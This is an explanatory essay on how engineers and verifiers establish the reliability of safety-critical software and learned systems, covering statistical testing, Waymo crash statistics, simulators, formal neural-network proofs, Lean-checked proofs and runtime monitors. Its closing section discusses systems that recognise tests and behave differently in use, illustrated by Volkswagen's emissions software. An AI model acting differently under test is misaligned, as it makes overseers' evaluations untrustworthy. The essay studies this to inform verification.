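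In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long testing such a requirement would take. They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. The average wait would be 114,000 years with 10 copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of these expensive systems.

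Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, and extends the curve to predict the rate after further fixes. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this curve and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

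Progress slows because frequent bugs tend to appear first, leaving rarer and rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

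The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard enough that different programmers get them wrong.

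Testing cannot establish that good versions fail independently, because joint failures are too rare. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. If she concluded that the versions were independent, she would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

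This affects the runway detector too, since its limit of 1 in 10,000 holds only if the detector and the radio guidance system fail independently. A verifier may not be able to confirm that the failures are independent by counting joint failures.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free period tells us about the next one. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer has no prior opinion about the rate. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of a further period t without failure is

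P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 30,000 approaches without a failure, the detector has an even chance of completing another 30,000 without one, which would take about 17 months at 400 flights a week. The chance is 91 per cent for 3,000 more approaches and 9 per cent for 300,000.

The verifier's 95 per cent confidence applies to the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, not to the detector's chance of completing another 30,000 approaches without a miss. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, that chance would be only 5 per cent.

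By the same formula, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must first see it run that long without failing. Evidence about how the supplier developed the system could justify a more favourable starting opinion, but most of the observer's confidence would have to come from that opinion rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must essentially believe the system has that median before the test begins.

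Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level they can test or give up measuring whether a system meets it, and they find neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method existed for validating such low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software, even when engineers combined evidence from testing, past products and mathematical proof.

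### The later reflections

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a paper they had written about 20 years earlier. They thought its basic message was still valid and found it discouraging that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system for the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million per demand. For a newer reactor design, the UK EPR, the limit was 1 in a billion.

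The paper by Littlewood and Strigini was meant only to show how much evidence each claim needs, leaving readers to judge whether they could obtain it. Many people cited it as setting a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone could demonstrate for software, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected this misreading. They considered it absurd to apply one limit both to a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and to air traffic control.

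They also did not accept that the difficulty of measurement justified approving systems without a numerical argument. If the evidence leaves only limited confidence in a system, they wanted the probabilities to reflect that, so that regulators and the public could decide whether to accept a less demanding requirement, at least early in the system's life.

The main technical change was cheaper computing, which had made very long simulated tests feasible. They said the size of the test therefore mattered less than whether the test equipment and the method of judging the outputs could be trusted.

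### Counting crashes per mile

Road vehicles are the largest experiment so far in establishing a failure rate through use. American drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in 2016, which Daniels and Tudor cite alongside Butler and Finelli's as evidence that statistical claims need very long tests. Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggested at the time that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them into service.

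Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has nearly reached that mileage, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Researchers have compared its cars with human drivers at several points along the way.

The early studies provided the most evidence about common outcomes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that this study, which it describes as peer-reviewed, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

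Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, with 64 such crashes (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

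The table shows how much chance could have affected the main results. The ranges are rough 95 per cent intervals calculated from the number of crashes, treating the human rate as exact. For the 56.7-million-mile study, the calculation uses the human rate from Waymo's later data, which implies about 12 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 2 for Waymo.

| Outcome | Driverless miles | Reported reduction | Rough 95% range |
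|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million | 68% | 60 to 75% |
| Suspected serious injury (56.7-million-mile study) | 56.7 million | 85% | 40 to 98% |
| Serious injury or worse (Waymo's own figures) | 270 million | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Chance is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage in police-reportable crashes. On Waymo's own figures, the same is now true of serious injuries. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about 57 over 270 million miles. Its reported reduction implies that its cars had about 3.

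It isn't yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.7 deaths in the same distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would narrowly fail the rule of three, because drivers with the ordinary human rate would have a 7 per cent chance of also having none. Waymo's figure for crashes with "serious injury or worse" doesn't answer the question, because it mostly reflects serious injuries, which far outnumber deaths.

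In some cities, there is also too little data to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that a typical driver covering its miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while its cars had none. But a typical driver would also have a 30 per cent chance of having none over that distance. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. With no serious crashes, that distance excludes only rates above 0.56 per million miles, which is 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo would need about 13 million miles there without a serious crash to exclude the human rate itself.

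The intervals account only for chance, but the result also depends on which crashes are counted. Companies must report many minor incidents that human drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash in which an airbag deployed counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and left the scene did not. By this standard, only 22 per cent of the 736 relevant automated-vehicle crashes across all companies were police-reportable. If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's reduction would have been 36 per cent instead of 68.

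Conditions differed as well. Waymo did not drive without a human on interstates or freeways during the study period, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that these roads account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so an equally violent crash can injure fewer people. Results also varied between cities, which the overall figure does not show. IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

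Waymo has probably changed its software many times over 270 million miles, so the totals probably combine results from different versions. They are good evidence that the service has been safer than human driving for common kinds of crash, but weaker evidence about the current version. They also don't measure the safety of other companies' vehicles. IIHS notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and that other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

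### Testing where failures are likely

Most developers need evidence before they have a large fleet in service, so they use simulators. Whether this saves time depends partly on how often the system handles an input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check their one-in-a-billion requirement in 1.3 years. A flight control system handles at least 10 inputs a second, so tests that took a tenth of a second each would save no time.

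A runway detector has to work only once per flight, but each approach involves many images. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, used the FlightGear flight simulator to make labelled images of airport signs, at about 30 a minute on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. If an approach takes 500 images, that computer would need almost a year to simulate the 30,000 approaches needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A thousand such computers would need about a year for a limit of 1 in 10 million, and 95 years for 1 in a billion.

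Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on difficult conditions. In importance sampling, they simulate these conditions more often than they occur in service, then correct for having done so. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = probability of the condition in service / probability of the condition in the test

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of runs.

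Suppose 0.1 per cent of approaches are in fog and the detector fails in 2 per cent of those. A tester simulates 10,000 approaches, half of them in fog, so each failure in fog has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. She can expect about 100 failures in the 5,000 fog runs. They contribute 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. If she had sampled approaches as they occur in service, she would have needed about 5 million to see 100 failures in fog, a thousand times the number of fog runs she simulated.

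Suppose the other 5,000 runs, in all other conditions, produce no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. They make up 99.9 per cent of approaches, so they could contribute almost the full 6 in 10,000 to the overall rate. This is 30 times the contribution from fog and 6 times the permitted limit, so the tester cannot accept the detector even though she has measured the fog problem well.

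She would need about 37,500 failure-free runs outside fog to show that the system meets the limit, compared with 30,000 in an ordinary zero-failure test, because fog already accounts for 2 of the 10 failures the limit allows per 100,000 approaches. Importance sampling let her measure a failure she already suspected with far fewer runs, but it did not reduce the testing needed to rule out failures nobody suspected.

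The method can mislead a tester whose suspicions are wrong. If the detector's real weakness were low sun, she would learn very little about it from the 5,000 fog runs. A failure outside fog has a weight of almost 2, so a single one would add almost 2 in 10,000 to the estimate. Her result would depend mainly on whether the 5,000 ordinary runs happened to include such a failure.

Adaptive stress testing uses a second learning program to search for a system's weaknesses. This program controls the simulated surroundings, for example by choosing gusts of wind or the movements of another aircraft. It is rewarded for making the system fail through a plausible sequence of events, and so learns to find such sequences. Developers may discover a failure much sooner this way than by random testing. But if the search finds nothing, they cannot work out a failure rate, since it may have missed failures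 that exist. Durand and colleagues add that the method works only for systems that make a sequence of decisions and did not yet apply to models that process single images.

For their runway detector, they used a surrogate model, a statistical model that stands in for the simulation and takes much less compute to run. The method first tests the detector at a few combinations of distance and glide angle, then fits a smooth surface to the results to predict the probability of failure at every other combination. It uses the surface to choose the next tests, mainly where failures seem likely or the prediction is uncertain. After several rounds, it estimates the failure rate from the surface, weighting each combination by how often it should occur in flight.

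Durand and colleagues took 33 rounds to estimate a rate of 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches. Random testing would take about 17,000 simulated approaches to estimate a similar rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. The comparison shows why surrogates are attractive, but it doesn't measure the saving, because the error in Durand and colleagues' unfinished estimate is unknown.

A surrogate can predict the detector's performance between tested conditions only if the detector behaves similarly under similar conditions. This is plausible for distance, since a runway gets gradually smaller in the image as the aircraft moves away. But Littlewood and Strigini warn against relying on continuity for software in general, because software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than from increasing stress. Durand and colleagues' surrogate varied only two conditions,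 so it could not reveal a weakness that depended on another condition, such as the time of day.

Importance sampling therefore depends on knowing in advance where the detector is likely to fail, and a surrogate depends on knowing in advance which conditions matter and how smoothly the detector responds to them. Verifiers can reach a conclusion with far fewer runs if that knowledge is sound, but if they are relying on a wrong assumption, so few runs give them little chance of discovering it.

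### Whether the simulator can be trusted

A simulator can judge every output automatically because it sets the runway's position in each image, whereas people must label images from real flights by hand. Butler and Finelli point out that judging whether an output is correct can take longer than running the test. But a simulated landing approach provides evidence about a real one only if the detector responds to both in the same way.

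A developer may have little real-world evidence that a system works. Dmitriev and colleagues built a detector for airport signs. They generated about 1,000 synthetic images at four simulated airports, varying the weather and time of day, and selected 500. They could not find a public collection of real airport signs, so they labelled about 50 frames from YouTube videos filmed in cockpits. They required the detector to find more than 95 per cent of signs. If each frame contains one sign, even a perfect score on 50 frames would not support this requirement with 95 per cent confidence, because that would take a perfect score on at least 59.

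They also trained the detector further on the real frames after testing it on them, so they could no longer use those frames as an independent test of the retrained version. This may be acceptable for their intended product, which reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. It would be much harder to defend for the autonomous aircraft they also discuss.

Durand and colleagues recommend validating any simulator with flight tests, and suggest flying the same combinations of distance and angle that the surrogate method selected. If the real detector fails at the same points as the simulated one, the simulator has passed a useful test. But counting failures in flight cannot confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000, since that would take another 30,000 real approaches. Engineers can learn more from each flight by comparing a quantity they can measure every time, such as the error in the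 position of each runway corner. They must then assume that a simulator that reproduces ordinary errors also reproduces rare failures. It won't if the rare failures come from something the simulator leaves out, such as a wet lens.

Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh a very good test result. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10 per cent have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of model they are boarding faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

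The same sum works for the runway detector. Suppose simulated tests support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the verifier is 90 per cent sure that the simulator is accurate. If it isn't, the real rate might be 1 in 100. The expected rate is then

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 900

or about 11 times the limit. More simulated approaches would barely change this, because the doubt is about the simulator itself.

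Strigini says that a weaker "backup" claim can reduce the initial risk, and that safe operation without surprises should gradually increase confidence in the system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the mathematics for such cautious claims in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). For the runway detector, a backup claim might be that the real failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 even if the simulator is wrong. The expected rate would then fall to about 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the limit. By the rule of three, supporting the backup claim would take about 3,000 approaches in a real aircraft without a failure.

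## Proving properties of a network and checking its outputs

Tests show how a network handles the inputs tested, and a verifier must use statistics to estimate how it handles the rest. Sometimes the verifier can avoid relying on such estimates. With access to the network's parameters, a computer may be able to prove that the network has a stated property for every input in a region. For some other tasks, the answers are easy to check, so the verifier can check each one as it arrives without knowing the system's error rate.

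### Robustness as a mathematical claim

Researchers often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer alone. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it for a single input x and a distance δ. The network is δ-locally robust at x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any one input value. In a photograph, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to δ. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can rise by one level of brightness, fall by one or stay the same, the image has 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

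A robust network can still be wrong. One that answers "no runway" to every image is perfectly robust.

A classifier usually gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest. To prove robustness, a tool has to show that the current label scores higher than every other label at every point in the region. In practice, this means calculating reliable limits on the network's output.

### Bounds on a very small network

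Two hidden units are enough to show the method. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

computes |x|, the absolute value of x, because at least one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

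Interval bound propagation pushes the range of possible inputs through the network step by step:

- x is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
- −x is also between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1.
- The sum is therefore between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is valid but too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, which the method does not rule out because it treats the two units as unrelated.

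Case splitting fixes this by cutting the range at zero, where the units switch on and off. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the units swap roles and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every permitted x, so the true limit is 1 and the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. If the required limit had been 0.9, the proof would have failed, and the tool could have given x = 1 as a counterexample.

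The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the input x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these two limits cancels x and shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without any splitting. Linear bounds are rarely this tight for larger networks, so the best tools use them first and split where they are too loose.

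### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which engineers had built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action ("clear of conflict"). The engineers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept continuous values, so even that many tests leave some inputs untested.

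Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and had the tool search for an input that violated each one. They proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Those 41 proofs took more than four and a half days of computing.

The search also found a fault in one network. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and the vertical gap between the aircraft was large, the network should have either repeated that advice or reported that there was no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

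Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition, where the organisers run every entry on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One question concerned a property on which Reluplex had run out of time.

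The competition covered 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Collins Aerospace predictor of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predictions stay stable, move in the right direction or stay in range | 45 | 17 | 62 |
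| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | About 1 to 1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters does not determine how hard a proof is. α,β-CROWN answered every question about the network with 138 million parameters but did not answer 77 about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers use more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the people who proposed the transformer questions had already removed the easy ones. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, and α,β-CROWN found violations for four in five of them.

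The networks in the competition are still far smaller than chatbots. The language models that Stanovsky and colleagues tested had at least 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

Durand and colleagues decided against formal proof for their runway detector in 2023, partly because the tools were slow and worked only on small networks with simple designs. The 2026 results weaken that objection. They also objected that most methods deal with independent changes to pixels, which can represent sensor noise, but miss changes such as a brighter or more saturated picture. This is still true of much of the table.

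### What a proof needs and what it covers

A proof tool needs a network's weights, but nobody has to interpret them. If the supplier withholds the weights, this kind of proof is impossible unless the supplier can provide a cryptographic proof about them.

SobolBox, a competition entry, is a verifier that uses only black-box access to a network. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation, and reports that a property holds if it finds none. On ACAS Xu, it reported that 115 properties held, fewer than each of the three leading tools. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the search can miss a violation. On a set of image-generating networks, the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers.

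Even a sound proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was too strict and the violations were false alarms. If a property is too weak, an unsafe network can satisfy it, and the verifier will produce a valid proof without revealing the problem.

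Katz and colleagues also did not prove that aircraft following the network's advice would avoid each other. Proving that requires combining the network with a model of how aircraft move.

Some of the proofs cover only tiny regions. One set of questions in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

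In another set, a small network classifies sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and checked whether the network gave the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a violation may be harmless. A rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

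### Who checks the proof tool

Like other software, proof tools have bugs. The competition organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, yet 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Errors can also arise because the mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, while computers round. Katz and colleagues said their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee a correct result.

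A false report of a violation is easier to catch than a false report that a property holds. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. A tool that reports that a property holds supplies no evidence, and the organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

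On the transformer questions, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the people who proposed these questions had removed most of those with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT may therefore have been right about all 200 properties or wrong about some that nobody could refute. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a checkable proof with each claim that a property holds.

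### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns an answer together with a certificate, which a much simpler program, called the checker, uses to confirm the answer.

Suppose a program claims that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, and offers as its certificate the numbers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 60, then calculates

3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12

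Any number that divides both 60 and 84 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The checker needs only multiplication, division and subtraction, and the check is equally valid whether the answer came from a careful programmer, a neural network or someone dishonest.

The verifier then has to examine the checker instead of the producer. The checker is a short conventional program, so engineers can trace each requirement to a line of code. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, however often the producer makes one. It may reject a right answer that arrives without a valid certificate, so how often the user gets an answer still depends on the producer's quality.

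A developer can also train a model to supply certificates, for instance by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its output. Researchers call such a model self-proving. If it gives a valid certificate in 90 per cent of cases, the user knows that those answers are right and can send the rest to a slower program. Without certificates, the user cannot tell which answers are wrong, even if the model finds the right divisor in 99 per cent of tests.

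### What a proof checker settled about 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can use the same approach for whole theorems. In the language Lean, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A proof in ordinary prose has no comparable check. In February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to tell without expert review whether such attempts are correct. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a newer model had solved ten open problems and translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word Lean authors use to mark a missing step.

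On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model's success rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. A runway detector that failed on most approaches would be useless, but a low success rate hardly matters for proofs that can be checked, because a mathematician can ignore the failed attempts and keep the proofs that Lean accepts.

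About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-produced mathematical proofs had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For these, Lean settles whether the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. OpenAI says the others may contain errors, and readers have to check them by hand. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 more.

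Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If an author intends to prove something about every object of a certain kind but accidentally defines the kind so that no such object exists, the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept it. A badly written property of a neural network has the same weakness. Checking the definitions and theorem is less work than checking the proof, since they are usually much shorter, but it still takes someone who understands the subject.

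Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. After the August release, Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Specialists also have to judge whether a result is important. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that reviewing major results can take years, and that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release had not endorsed its findings.

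How easily a buyer can check an output depends partly on whether they ask for it in prose or in a formal language such as Lean. A specification for critical software could require the supplier to deliver a machine-checked proof with the code, and leave open whether a person or a model writes either one.

### Monitors and backup controllers

No certificate can show that a patch of pixels is a runway, so for tasks like this engineers often settle for a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the learned system and checks for signs that an output is wrong. When it finds one, a simpler backup takes over. Durand and colleagues rely on this arrangement, using conventional subsystems that go through the usual certification to limit and monitor the detector's output.

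A car shows how a backup can make a learned component safe without anyone proving anything about it. Suppose a network plans the route and speed, and the backup can only brake. The car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to start braking, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. The monitor lets the network drive as long as the nearest obstacle is more than 50 metres ahead, plus a margin for the time between checks, and otherwise applies the brakes. The car will then stop before reaching a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does.

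The guarantee depends on the brakes working, the road being dry enough and the distance being correct. The distance is often the hardest of these to ensure. Getting it from another neural network moves the problem from planning to perception. Radar gives the monitor a more independent source, but it can also fail.

### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose a detector fails once in 10,000 uses, and a monitor catches 99.9 per cent of those failures. The monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000, so

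P(undetected failure) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Two components with modest failure rates seem to have reached a limit that would take 30 million failure-free uses to demonstrate directly.

The verifier still has to establish that the monitor catches 99.9 per cent of detector failures. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 failures, all of which the monitor catches. If it misses one, the verifier needs about 4,700. A detector that fails once in 10,000 uses takes about 30 million uses to produce 3,000 failures, so the monitor saves no testing if the verifier relies on naturally occurring failures.

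It reduces testing only if engineers can produce failures faster, for example by searching for them in a simulator or by altering images. The 3,000 failures must then represent those that occur in service, including kinds the engineers did not think to stage.

The 99.9 per cent must also be the monitor's success rate when the detector has failed, since its success rate on ordinary inputs may be much higher. A weakness shared by the monitor and the detector would make the calculation wrong, as would one shared by the detector and the radio guidance system. If 1 in 100 detector failures comes from dirt on a lens that also blinds the monitor, undetected failures occur at least once in a million uses.

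False alarms matter too, because the backup can fail. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of uses, it activates the backup about 100 times for every real failure. A backup that fails once in 1,000 activations would then cause a failure about once in 100,000 uses, 100 times the rate of detector failures that the monitor misses. To reduce backup failures to 1 in 10 million uses, the backup could fail only about once in 100,000 activations. A more sensitive monitor can make the system less safe if the backup is a risky manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop on a motorway.

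### Tasks with and without a cheap check

The value of checking outputs depends on the task:

| Task | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the factors of a large number | Multiply them | Whether each factor can be divided further |
| Planning a timetable | Compare it with every constraint | Whether a better timetable exists |
| Proving a theorem | Run Lean on a formal proof | Whether the statement is the intended one, new or important |
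| Writing software | Run a set of tests | What the program does on other inputs |
| Predicting when a part will wear out | Wait for it to wear out | Whether to replace it today |
| Finding pedestrians in an image | Compare with radar or a human's labels | Pedestrians that both missed |
| Giving medical or financial advice | Ask an expert who knows the person | Whether the expert is right |

The factors, the timetable and the formal proof are easy to check because a computer can compare them with a precise rule. Software can be partly checked. The prediction can be checked reliably, but too late to inform the decision. A buyer can still use such checks over several years to judge the predictor.

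There is no easy way to check advice, because checking it takes about as much knowledge as giving it. Pedestrian detection is easy to check only in part. When a network reports a pedestrian, a monitor can look for a solid object in that place, but when the network reports nothing, the monitor has to search the whole scene for anyone it missed, which is the same task the engineers gave the network.

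## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Every behavioural test relies on the system acting in use as it did under test. If a runway detector completes 30,000 test approaches without a miss, the verifier learns something about its failure rate under test, but the buyer needs to know its failure rate in service. The two rates can differ even when the weather, distances and airports match, because the supplier may have tailored the detector to the test, or the detector may behave differently when it is being tested. Running more test approaches gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, but doesn't show how far the rate in service differs from it.

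### A car that recognised its test

The best-known case of behaviour under test differing from behaviour in use involved diesel cars, not a machine-learned system. US regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) a diesel car may emit. They test the car in a laboratory on a standard driving cycle and largely leave the engineering to the manufacturer. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road, some emitting up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

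Software in Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to an official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced their effect in normal driving.

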